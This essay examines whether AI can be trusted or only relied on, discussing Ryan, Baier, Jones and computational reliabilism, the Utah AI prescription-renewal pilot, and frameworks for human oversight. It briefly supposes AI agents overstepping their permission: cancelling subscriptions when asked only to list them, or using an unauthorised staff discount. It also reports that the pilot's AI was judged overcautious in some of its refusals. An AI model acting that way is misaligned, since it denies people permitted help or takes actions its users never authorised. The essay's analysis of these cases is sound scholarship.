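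For Katherine Hawley, trusting people means believing that they have a commitment and relying on them to meet it. They are trustworthy in that respect if they do what they are committed to doing, whatever their motives. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes her example of someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work and a colleague who eats the leftovers. The colleague relies on the extra food but has no grounds for feeling betrayed if there is none one day, unless the two had agreed to share lunch.

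This casts doubt on the usual verdict about the employer. He arguably made a commitment to treat his staff fairly when he hired them under laws that require it, and he keeps that commitment. By Hawley's standard, he seems trustworthy in that one respect, however unpleasant he is. Margaret Urban Walker, who understood trust in terms of what we hold people responsible for, also accepted that fear of penalties may motivate a trustworthy person.

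Commitments do not explain every case of trust either. Andrew Kirton describes a navy sailor whose ship had sunk and who felt betrayed when rescuers went first to the officers, who were fairly safe in lifeboats, while he was struggling in the water. The rescuers kept their duty to save officers first, but the sailor had trusted them to break it.

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill cared more about whether people place their trust well than about how much they trust. People often trust deceivers and fail to trust those who are honest. She also thought that judging someone's reliability is different from trusting them. Competent people with the same evidence should reach similar conclusions about how reliable someone has been, but they may still differ over whether to trust that person. For instance, enemies who sign a peace treaty place some trust in people with a terrible record. Her distinction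 implies that a campaign to raise public trust in AI could succeed completely without any system becoming safer.

### Ryan's case against "trustworthy AI"

Ryan (2020) used these theories in *In AI We Trust* to argue that the expert group should stop using the phrase "trustworthy AI". He sorted them into three accounts of what it means for A to trust B to do something. On the rational account, trust is A's prediction about B's behaviour. On the affective account, which follows Baier and Jones, A expects B to act out of goodwill. On the normative account, A expects B to do what B ought to do, and holds B responsible for it. Ryan then divided trust into five components and asked which an AI system could satisfy.

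| Component | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Can AI satisfy it, in Ryan's view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is confident that B will do it | needed | needed | needed | yes |
| A believes B is competent to do it | needed | needed | needed | yes |
| A is vulnerable to what B does | needed | needed | needed | yes |
| B could betray A | not needed | needed | needed | no |
| B has the right motive | any motive will do | goodwill towards A | a commitment to the relationship with A | no |

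The argument runs as follows:

1. Nothing can be worthy of trust unless it is the kind of thing people can trust.
2. An AI system can inspire confidence, be competent and leave people vulnerable to what it does.
3. It cannot betray anyone, because only full moral agents can do that.
4. It has no goodwill, because it feels nothing, and nobody can hold it responsible for breaking a commitment.
5. So AI fails both the affective and the normative account.
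6. AI passes the rational account, but that account describes reliance and not trust.
7. So people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and AI cannot be trustworthy.

Step 2 is the least controversial. Ryan cites a survey in which half of 1,000 Americans feared AI, but people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. Competence depends mostly on engineering. Even people who never chose to use AI can be vulnerable to it, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a self-driving car.

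For step 3, Ryan used an example from an opponent, Tavani, whose *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics* (2015) argued that people and machines can have relationships of trust. Tavani imagined a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. His wife urgently needs to get to hospital, so he tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani felt that the robot had let him down, but he conceded that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because its programming left it no freedom to act differently.

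One of Ryan's own examples shows a gap in step 4. He thinks a dog that tears up the sofa can only disappoint its owner. But a dog has feelings and may well care about its owner, so a lack of feeling can't be what disqualifies it from being trusted. A better explanation is that nobody can reasonably hold a dog responsible, which is also true of software.

Much depends on step 6, because AI fully meets the rational account's conditions for trust. Ryan returned to the example of the sexist employer to show that this account is not really about trust. If trust were just prediction, the women could trust him because of his record. Ryan thought that was plainly wrong, but Hawley's and Walker's theories suggest he may be mistaken. His conclusion can stand without the example, though, because the employer has duties and will answer for breaching them, whereas software will not. The argument is therefore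 stronger when it is about responsibility than when it is about feelings.

Responsibility was also Ryan's main practical worry. He thought it would be absurd for a manufacturer to blame a self-driving car's autonomy for a crash caused by a fault in the car's decision-making. Calling the car trustworthy makes that excuse easier, because it treats the car like a person who could have let us down. He recommended saying "reliable AI" or just "AI", and keeping "trustworthy" for the organisations that build and use it.

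Ryan gave no evidence that the phrase has this effect, which is an empirical question. The European guidelines call AI trustworthy and also require people to answer for it, as he acknowledged by quoting them on accountability. A manufacturer could just as easily use the word "reliable" to avoid responsibility, by saying that its car had passed every test.

### What conversational systems and agents change

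Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, systems built for specific tasks such as detecting insurance fraud. He set aside general AI, which would have abilities like a person's, as speculative. Some of his premises fit less well with today's chatbots, which answer questions on almost any subject, and with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Ryan described a machine's emotional reactions as pre-defined responses that a programmer had put there. That description doesn't fit a chatbot that has learned from enormous quantities of text and composes replies nobody wrote, so he can no longer use it to support the premise. This doesn't mean that the chatbot feels anything. Its fluent expressions of concern are poor evidence of feeling, since the text it learned from is full of them.

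Jones's later theory challenges the argument more strongly. It requires a trustworthy party to recognise that someone is counting on it and to treat this as a reason to act. Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that a mistake on her visa form would cost her a job, and the assistant then checks the form twice. If treating something as a reason depends only on behaviour, the assistant seems to have done so. If it requires caring about her, the assistant may only have reacted to words that usually call for care. There is no agreed test for deciding which description is correct.

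Baier thought that people who trust someone usually give that person discretion over something they value, and AI agents also have this discretion. Her example was a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Even a well-meaning babysitter who does this is untrustworthy, because nobody put the walls in the babysitter's care. An agent with access to someone's email and bank card can overstep in the same way, for example by cancelling a subscription when asked only to list them. People can identify this fault without knowing the agent's motives, so some of the vocabulary of trust is useful here even if Ryan is right about feelings.

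The premise about responsibility has changed least. A chatbot can write "I promise to keep this private", but the company decides what to store, so any commitment is the company's. An AI agent that empties a bank account cannot repay the money or lose a professional licence. Greater ability does not change this, though legislators could by giving such systems property and legal duties.

### Is there a kind of trust meant for machines?

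*Can we trust robots?* (Coeckelbergh, 2012) sets out an approach in which the social relationship comes first and people already trust within it before they deliberate. Nobody, on this view, is entirely in control of whether they trust. Coeckelbergh rejects the starting point of most theories, in which separate individuals decide whether to trust each other. He treats robots as neither human nor mere tools. A robot that talks and responds can appear to people as a "quasi-other", and they may then have "quasi-trust" in it, regardless of what, if anything, is going on inside it.

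This is persuasive as a description of how people behave, and theories that recognise only reliance have trouble explaining it. Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, counts this among the objections to Ryan's side, since denying that anyone trusts AI means denying an attitude that some people really have. Al still argues against applying the concept of trust to AI, because of the function trust serves.

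Ryan answered that quasi-trust is just misplaced trust. Suppose a lonely man confides in a companion robot because it seems to listen. He can't tell from its manner whether the manufacturer keeps recordings. Sweeney (2023) concluded that trust in social robots, unlike trust in people, must rest on an independent judgement of the product's reliability. Coeckelbergh can explain why the man trusts the robot, but whether he *should* is a separate question. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) also treats the two questions separately.

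Zanotti and colleagues argued that the idea of trustworthy AI has a practical use because it reminds people to look beyond performance. Software for detecting skin cancer can do as well as doctors in tests and still perform much worse on dark skin, because the data contained too few dark-skinned patients. It may also be impossible to find out why the software gave a diagnosis, or who is responsible for a wrong one. In their view, the word "reliable" does not cover all of these problems.

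They therefore proposed a concept of trust in AI that is separate from trust between people but shares three features with it. Both kinds of trust start from reliability, add an ethical requirement, and offer some assurance when people are at risk. When someone climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague holds it, the assurance is the colleague's moral obligation not to let go on purpose. With AI, the assurance comes from fairness, openness, respect for people's autonomy and human oversight. Metzinger's objection does not apply to this concept because it does not require AI to have motives. They did not want a further concept for lifts and thermostats, which act less independently than AI systems and are easier to understand.

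The proposal is coherent, but it may not be needed, because critics could extend "reliance" to include ethical standards and leave "trust" alone. Zanotti and colleagues replied that reliance hardly captures risk and vulnerability, but their own example of reliance is a seat belt, which people wear because they might crash. Their better reply was that extending "reliance" might encourage engineers to treat ethics as one more technical specification, and so take responsibility away from people. That danger seems just as great when a product is called "trustworthy". Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, shared the underlying concern that talk of "mere reliance" makes a car that drives children to school sound comparable to a shelf.

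*Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) tries to do without a special concept of trustworthiness for AI. It starts from a general theory that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and argues that AI systems have obligations because they have functions. A heart ought to pump blood, and something is wrong with one that doesn't, although nobody blames it. Similarly, a diagnostic system ought to identify disease because its designers made it for that purpose, and it is trustworthy at that task if it is strongly enough disposed to do it. This also explains why policymakers often ask for safety and explainability, since a system that lacks them will often fail to do its job.

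The theory has the considerable advantage of not appealing to feelings or blame. Its weakness is that a system's function can be bad. If criminals designed a program to trick pensioners out of their savings, it would meet its obligations by doing so efficiently, but it would be odd to call it trustworthy. One commentator proposed taking a system's obligations from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice. A diagnostic system would then have roughly the same obligations to patients as medical professionals do. But someone other than the system has to decide what those norms are and enforce them.

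### Trusting the institutions behind AI

Jeff Buechner and Tavani argued in 2011 that much trust extends beyond relationships between two individuals. They built on Walker's idea that people have default trust in whole zones, such as a city or a hospital, where they expect everyone to behave properly without having anyone particular in mind. Someone who bids in an eBay auction, for example, depends on sellers, support staff, developers and software. If people already have such expectations of a whole network, Buechner and Tavani saw no reason to exclude its machines.

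They also pointed out that a passenger who gets bad service can resent an airline without resenting any of its staff. Ryan used the same example against them, arguing that if the passenger trusts the airline and not each attendant, then the eBay user trusts eBay and not its algorithms. That seems right, because trust in a whole does not automatically extend to every part. Still, the network view describes ordinary experience well. A claimant who gets a letter from the benefits office usually can't tell which parts of the decision a machine made, and can only hold the office accountable for the whole decision.

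Like software, a company has no feelings, but Jones allowed in 1996 that companies could be trustworthy. She thought only things with wills could be trusted, and interpreted "will" generously enough to include firms and government bodies. She also wrote that agents could be "natural or artificial", though she probably had organisations in mind. Organisations can make commitments, pay compensation and dismiss the managers responsible. According to Bennett's *Trusting groups* (2023), Hawley still doubted that the difference between trust and reliance applied to groups. Bennett replied that an account of trust based on commitments can preserve the difference.

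Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, combined the two ideas by requiring the technology to be reliable and the other agents involved to be trustworthy. In the benefits office, the software would have to score claims accurately, and officials would have to correct its mistakes even when no claimant had complained. This is close to Ryan's position, except that Song called the result trustworthy AI.

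Other writers thought institutions should not begin by asking for trust. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2022) argued that worry about a "public trust deficit" in medical AI distracts from what would earn trust. Because trust leaves people exposed, they argued, governments should first make reliance safe through strong, enforceable law that provides ways to address problems and imbalances of power. Trust could then grow and would be deserved. A patient would not have to believe in a software company's goodwill if a regulator could withdraw its product and a court could make the company pay.

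The law has not made the employer in Potter's example a better man, but it has secured decent treatment for the women who work for him, and most of them would surely prefer that to an unregulated boss who means well. He could still pass women over for promotion in ways that no tribunal could prove, though, and a company can likewise meet every rule while keeping quiet about a defect that no inspector knows to look for. Regulation should come first, but people will still depend to some extent on what organisations do when nobody can check.

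### Which disagreements are only about words?

The philosopher Alberto Giubilini, discussing ChatGPT, pointed out that people who say they cannot trust AI may mean either of two things. They may mean that it makes too many mistakes, which better engineering could fix. Or they may mean that it is a tool, and that trust and distrust are both the wrong attitudes towards a tool, however well it is engineered.

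Much of Ryan's dispute with Zanotti and colleagues is verbal in this second way. Both sides want accurate systems and people who answer for them. A benefits office could ask suppliers for "trustworthy AI" or for "reliable AI from a trustworthy company" and demand the same tests, records and appeals either way. The wording would matter only if someone took "reliable" to mean that fairness was optional, or "trustworthy" to mean that the software could take the blame.

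Inspectors who assess only products can miss important differences between the organisations that use them. Two offices may run identical software, but one reopens a disputed claim within a week and the other ignores complaints. A certificate for the software would not distinguish between them, so on Ryan's and Song's views, somebody must examine the offices as well. Coeckelbergh's dispute with Ryan affects how companies should design robots. If quasi-trust is a normal part of life with robots, a company may reasonably build a companion robot that invites it, but if it is misplaced trust, the company has a duty to discourage it.

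The choice of definition can also affect how much human checking the system gets. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treated trust as a property of reliance that increases as people put less effort into monitoring. Staff who trusted the benefits software in this sense would check fewer of its scores, and Ferrario held that they should do so only as far as the software's objective qualities justify. For Zanotti and colleagues, human oversight helps make a system trustworthy, so a manager could not use the system's trustworthiness as a reason to remove that oversight.

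Some precautions are compatible with both views. A father who lends his daughter the car and secretly follows her home does not trust her, but a father who buys extra insurance can trust her as much as he did before. Similarly, an office could stop checking every score but keep a compensation fund and a way to switch the software off.

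## Is reliability enough to justify depending on AI?

When a benefits office stops checking individual scores, it depends on the software being right about claims that nobody will look at. Several philosophers have argued that good evidence of reliability can justify this kind of dependence, even if nobody can explain how the software reaches its results. Some regulators already act on a version of that argument.

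### Justified belief without an explanation

The argument comes from process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to understand the process. For example, people could justifiably believe what they saw long before anyone knew how the eye works.

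Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, adapted reliabilism to computer simulations. A large simulation takes so many steps that no one could check them all, and philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could hardly use large simulations. Under Durán and Formanek's alternative, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if the belief comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

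An example from Goldman shows why reliability is worth having. An unreliable espresso machine may make a good cup today by luck, but that gives little reason to expect another tomorrow. If a reliable machine made today's cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too.

Goldman's theory requires only that the process *be* reliable, whether or not anyone has evidence of it. That would be too lax for a hospital, which might be using good software by sheer luck. Durán and Formanek therefore added that researchers need reasons for thinking a system reliable, and they described four sources of such reasons:

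- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models of the same thing. If all of them give the same result, it is less likely to come from one model's simplifications.
- *A history of successes and failures* with earlier systems and methods.
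- *Expert knowledge*, which on its own is rather weak evidence because experts can be idiosyncratic.

These sources must also be reliable, so the reasons form a chain. Durán and Formanek admitted that they could not say where the chain ends, and they had no way to measure how much each source should count.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied the theory to medicine. They imagined "dose-AI", an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the system is reliable, even though none of them can explain how the system calculated it. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defended the same approach for algorithms in general.

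Durán and Jongsma also argued that demanding explanations raises the same problem of trust that explanations are meant to solve. The tool that explains an opaque system is usually another program. It may show clearly which parts of a scan mattered most, but it could be wrong, so doctors would need some reason to believe it. Testing the tool might give them one, but then they would be relying on tested reliability. Explanations still have value, and Durán and Jongsma counted transparency as a further sign of reliability.

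*Of Opaque Oracles* (2025) argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting it. Its example is AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists already use this way. Scientists still need convincing tests for the task at hand, and they need to be able to trust the researchers who ran them.

### The recipe machine in the field

In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, the philosopher Sam Baron (2025) extended the argument from belief to trust. He accepted that some kinds of trust probably require explanations. If I trust a friend to feed my cat out of goodwill, I need some idea of why she does what she does. But he thought it was a mistake to trust AI this way, because current systems have no goodwill. The kinds of trust that suit AI are more modest, such as giving a system discretion over a task or using it without constantly questioning it, and Baron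 concluded that these don't require explanations.

On ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an Australian radio programme, Baron imagined finding an alien device that is very good at suggesting recipes. Nobody could explain how it worked, even in principle, but Baron said it would be reasonable to rely on it after enough of its recipes had turned out well. Baron added that if a system fails, any moral blame belongs to the people who made it.

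Baron claimed that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have enough good evidence from its past performance, which Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, called "a sound inductive basis". Ning Fan replied that such systems are not proper objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson sided with Baron, whose case he thought stronger than Fan allowed.

That condition is easy to meet with recipes. The person who relies on the device eats every dish, notices every failure at once and loses at most one meal. But a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a benefits office may not hear from a claimant who gives up. Baron seems right that a good track record can justify relying on AI even without an explanation, but in many of the cases that matter most, a good track record is hard to establish.

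### Systems licensed to act alone

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and indicates whether the clinic should refer the patient. No specialist has to read the image. In the 900-patient trial behind the decision, the software correctly identified about 87 per cent of those with the disease and 90 per cent of those without it. It missed about one case in eight, but many people with diabetes would otherwise have had no eye examination that year.

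Driverless taxis have a much longer record. Researchers at Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, compared 56.7 million miles of driving up to January 2025 with human driving. They found that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo still has to report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, and in 2024 it recalled its software after two of its cars hit the same towed truck. California suspended the permits of another company, Cruise, in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The regulators kept the power to take the cars off the road, though they did not require anyone to approve each driving decision.

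In Utah, software from a company called Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression, under a twelve-month agreement, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). State and federal laws do not allow AI to do this. Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene, the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, though the company expected to automate the process fully soon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

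The original plan, as Healthesystems described it, was for doctors to review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reached a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* later reported that the company would sample only 10 per cent of cases in the second phase. It also gave results for the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

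| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| The first or a second doctor agreed | 698 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 22 |

The measure in the third row favours the system, because a second doctor looked at a case only if the first had not approved it. A second opinion could therefore raise the system's score but not lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small, though the state has started an independent review. When the AI declined to renew on clinical grounds, doctors thought it was overcautious 31 per cent of the time.

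In January, Doctronic told Deseret News (2026) that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time. In the pilot, the first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. The two figures may measure different tasks, so they don't show that the system got worse. A single percentage means little without knowing what the system was doing and who was judging it.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious incidents, but outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The software may not issue new prescriptions or renew controlled drugs. The company sends the state monthly reports, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor.

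It is less clear who would pay for a mistake. State agreements of this kind can include restitution to users and civil fines, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. But the health-law scholar Michelle Mello pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm, as Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports.

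### Reliable under which conditions?

Evidence that a system is reliable under one set of conditions may not apply under another. Durán and Jongsma gave the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. The pneumonia model's predictions for patients with asthma were likewise accurate only while hospitals kept sending those patients to intensive care.

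Very rare failures are difficult to rule out by experience alone. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed a software architect who works on driver assistance and aims for a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. To be 95 per cent confident from test drives alone that it had met that target, the company would need about 300 million hours without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years to complete those hours. Engineers therefore also need evidence from inside the system, such as checks on each component, which nobody could get from Baron's alien device.

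Conditions also change after a system goes into use. A recession may bring the benefits office many claimants unlike those in its data, and the software's accuracy may slowly fall. This is called drift, and the usual remedy is to update the software. But updates cause another problem, which *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines. Update opacity occurs when expert users cannot tell why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

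Suppose a system for reading scans makes 100 mistakes in every 10,000 scans, mostly on patients with old scars, and the radiologists have learned to double-check those patients. An update removes these mistakes but introduces 100 new ones on patients with dense tissue. The system is still 99 per cent accurate, so a test of overall accuracy would show no change, but the radiologists are now double-checking the wrong patients.

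Ferrario and Hatherley found that the EU's AI Act only partly deals with this. The Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", such as a change to its intended purpose. Many smaller updates don't count as substantial but can still affect how much users should rely on the outputs. Telling users about every update would overwhelm them, and stopping updates would let drift continue. Ferrario and Hatherley proposed that developers track several aspects of a system's performance and notify users when a change crosses a threshold that matters for their work, so a doctor and an auditor would get different notices.

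Better engineering could address most of this objection. Developers can keep old versions, run them alongside new ones and list the cases where the results differ. But somebody still has to set the thresholds for how much difference is acceptable, and a supplier has an incentive to set them high. A contract or a regulator also has to settle whether a hospital has the authority to refuse an update.

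### Who bears the errors?

A system's average accuracy doesn't show who suffers from its mistakes. If an office makes a million decisions, one per person, and 99 per cent are right, 10,000 are wrong. If a group of 20,000 people bears half of those errors, one in four of its members gets a wrong decision, compared with about one in 200 people outside the group.

| | People | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
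| The group | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25% |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 5,000 | about 0.5% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

Members of the group are about 49 times as likely to get a wrong decision. The overall figure also gives the office no reason to help them first. If engineers remove 2,500 errors, overall accuracy rises to 99.25 per cent no matter who benefits. But the group's error rate falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent if all those errors affected its members, and doesn't change if none did.

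This is awkward for computational reliabilism because it is unclear which process has to be reliable. It could be the use of the software on claimants in general, where it is right 99 per cent of the time, or on this group, where it is right only 75 per cent of the time. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every form of reliabilism. An official who knows that a claimant belongs to the group should use the 75 per cent figure, but one who doesn't know will be far too confident in the software's result.

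According to Buijsman's summary in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), Maya Krishnan responds to worries about discrimination by arguing that engineers can find this kind of bias by comparing a system's results across groups, without explaining the system, and that they have techniques for correcting it. That is right for the group in the table if the office records who belongs to it and eventually learns which decisions were wrong. But the system might instead discriminate against people who have recently changed their surname, a group the office may never have thought to count.

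Engineering can't settle how to share out the errors that remain. Suppose a repair would spare the group 4,000 errors but cause 6,000 more among everyone else. The group's error rate would fall from 25 to 5 per cent, and everyone else's would rise from 0.5 to about 1.1 per cent. The total would rise by 2,000, but the errors would be spread much more evenly. Choosing between the two versions is a decision about justice, and the supplier has no special right to make it. The same is true of deciding how much worse it is to stop somebody's rent money than to pay it a day late. A simple error rate counts each as one mistake.

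### The wrong target

A system can also be good at something it should not be doing. Buijsman considers software that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test if, for example, the photographs of criminals all came from police files. Computational reliabilism gives grounds for rejecting this system even if it does well on the test, because expert knowledge is one of the theory's four sources and experts don't regard the shape of a face as a sign of criminality.

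Reliability does not require a legitimate purpose. Imagine that a benefits office buys software to predict which claimants will give up if the office stops their payments. The predictions could pass every test and agree with everything psychologists know about discouragement. Better engineering would only make the software more harmful. The objection is that the office has no right to save money this way, whether software or a clerk makes the predictions.

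Sometimes an AI system's target is reasonable for most people but wrong for one of them. Durán and Jongsma discuss a system that ranks treatments by how long patients live, and a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering. Designers can partly solve this by having the system list several treatments with their risks, but the patient still has to choose.

An AI agent can also be good at a task and still do it in a way that isn't permitted. If told to book the cheapest possible flight, it might use a staff discount that its owner has no right to. Better training and containment may make such behaviour rarer, but people have to decide what an agent may do before engineers can enforce those limits.

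### From a justified belief to a justified decision

Durán and Jongsma argued that reliability justifies doctors in *believing* an AI's output, but that whether to act on it is a further question. Their example is an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction, and both think they are putting safety first.

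Suppose the system gives each of 100 babies a 20 per cent risk of infection, and exactly 20 of them would develop it. Treating them all gives antibiotics to 80 babies who would never have had the infection, while waiting means that 20 become ill before treatment starts. A more accurate system would leave fewer such dilemmas, but as long as some uncertainty remains, someone has to decide which risk is worse.

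Durán and Jongsma concluded that humans must stay in the loop. That follows for the patient who wants to avoid suffering, since her doctor can only learn this by talking to her. It is less obvious for routine cases. A hospital could decide in advance to treat every baby above a certain risk, publish its reasons and let the software apply the rule. People would still have made the value judgement, but only once for everybody.

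Buijsman objected that the case for reliability also fails by its defenders' own standard, which is better outcomes. Where a person makes the final decision, an accurate system may not improve outcomes, because people in experiments often ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Explanations can also help an organisation find out what went wrong and fix it. Buijsman thought that people must be able to explain the decision, but he did not conclude that every system must be explainable, because people can sometimes explain a decision without explaining the software. For example, if an opaque program draws a radiologist's attention to a shadow, the radiologist can look at it and say why it is a tumour.

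His point about ignored advice hardly applies to IDx-DR or a driverless taxi, because neither needs a person to approve its output. His point about correcting mistakes still applies to both. Engineers can often correct mistakes using logs and repeated tests, but a patient who wants to challenge a referral needs someone with the authority to reopen it.

In Utah, the dispute over authority has been as important as the error rates. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board sent a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot and complaining that it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials replied that they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly, and they later set up a joint working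 group with the board. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that the programme's own five-member oversight board consisted of AI specialists and included no doctors.

The two sides also disagree about how good the system has to be. Some medical experts want AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, who train for years before they get a licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the AI should have to see a patient's existing health records, and argued against a stricter standard than ordinary practice, where doctors often renew prescriptions without full records. More data will show how often the software makes mistakes, but the state still has to choose what to compare it with. Meanwhile, the programme had grown to cover pilots by four companies by October 2026, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment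 expands* (2026).

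## What is human oversight, and what does the law require?

Doctors, pharmacists and state officials all helped to oversee Utah's automated prescription renewals, but they had different information and could respond to problems in different ways. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of human oversight that covers all of them: deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task.

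This activity has two parts. Monitoring means observing the system's behaviour and comparing it with a benchmark, such as an agreed error rate, a legal standard or the norms of a profession. Intervening means acting when monitoring reveals a risk, for example by correcting an output, stopping the system, passing a case to somebody senior or retraining the software. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned the work to someone, so a nurse who happens to notice a wrong diagnosis isn't carrying out oversight in this sense.

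Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The easiest way to do that is handover, where people take over when the system fails. Error detection is harder, because overseers have to notice that a system that seems to be working has given a bad result. Synergy is harder still, because people have to overrule the system when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, so that the two together do better than either alone.

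### A head scan in three layers

One of their examples is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist or emergency doctor then decides what to do. The diagnosis, the tool, the doctor and the hospital's protocols make up the task layer. Possible failures in this layer include a missed bleed, a late diagnosis or an unnecessary operation.

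The oversight layer consists of the people, technology and working arrangements for dealing with those risks. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, a clinical safety officer watches for drift, and software records diagnoses and flags possible mistakes. The hospital has to give these people time for the work and decide who is responsible for what. The layers describe roles, so one person can work in both. A radiologist who uses the tool to make a diagnosis works in the task layer. When she overrides a wrong output and reports it, she is also doing oversight.

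Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the tool starts to miss small bleeds in the scanner's images.

- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist sees a bleed in a scan to which the tool gave a probability of 3 per cent, and corrects that patient's report. Checking outputs one at a time like this is also called case-by-case review.
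- *Systemic oversight* deals with many outputs together and can change the system or the way people use it. The safety officer finds that the tool missed 12 of last month's 80 bleeds, compared with 3 of 80 the month before, and that ten of the 12 came from the new scanner. The hospital stops using the tool on those images until the developer has retrained it.
- *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer learns from patient reports that the tool has fallen below the accuracy promised in the contract, and orders the developer to retrain it.

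Each kind of oversight makes up for a weakness in the others. The radiologist on duty sees one missed bleed, which could be chance. The safety officer can see the pattern, partly because radiologists report what they correct, but the monthly figures come too late to help the patient in the scanner now.

Engineers and policymakers often use two shorter labels. A person is "in the loop" if the system's output has no effect until that person acts, as when a radiologist must sign every report. A person is "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in, as when a supervisor monitors a fleet of driverless taxis. Both labels describe only when somebody can act on a single output, so they don't cover systemic or compliance oversight. They also don't cover whether the person has enough knowledge, time and freedom to disagree, so a radiologist who must sign every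 report is in the loop even with only ten seconds for each scan.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argued that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold. The first is *causal power*, the ability to change what the system does or its effects. An overseer lacks this if the stop button is broken, or if they have a right to object but managers always ignore objections. The second is *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the situation, including that there is a risk and what would reduce it. The third is *self-control*, the ability to choose and carry out an action. People can lose it through exhaustion, or because a task such as watching self-driving vehicles all day is too dull for anyone to stay focused.

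The fourth condition, *fitting intentions*, means that the overseer wants to do the job properly. For example, a racist who oversees a university's admissions software might override it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has the power, knowledge and self-control he needs, but he uses them to cause the kind of harm he is supposed to prevent.

Sterz and colleagues adopt an account of responsibility in which causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An effective overseer is therefore someone who is morally responsible for reducing a risk and intends to reduce it. On this account, if a hospital allows a radiologist ten seconds per scan, and nobody could spot a small bleed in that time, she is not morally responsible for missing it, even though her name is on the report.

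Measures that help with one condition can damage another. Overseers who have to justify their decisions may pay closer attention, but if they must file a report every time they override the system, they may stop overriding it. Conflicting duties can also discourage overseers from intervening. A personnel manager may have to invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If correcting it means inviting people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason to leave the ranking unchanged.

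How much knowledge or power an overseer needs depends on the job. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing admissions software may only need to be able to disregard its recommendations. Sterz and colleagues left their definition vague for this reason, so a hospital cannot use it to tell whether its radiologists know enough. The four conditions are more useful for finding out why oversight failed than for certifying in advance that it will work.

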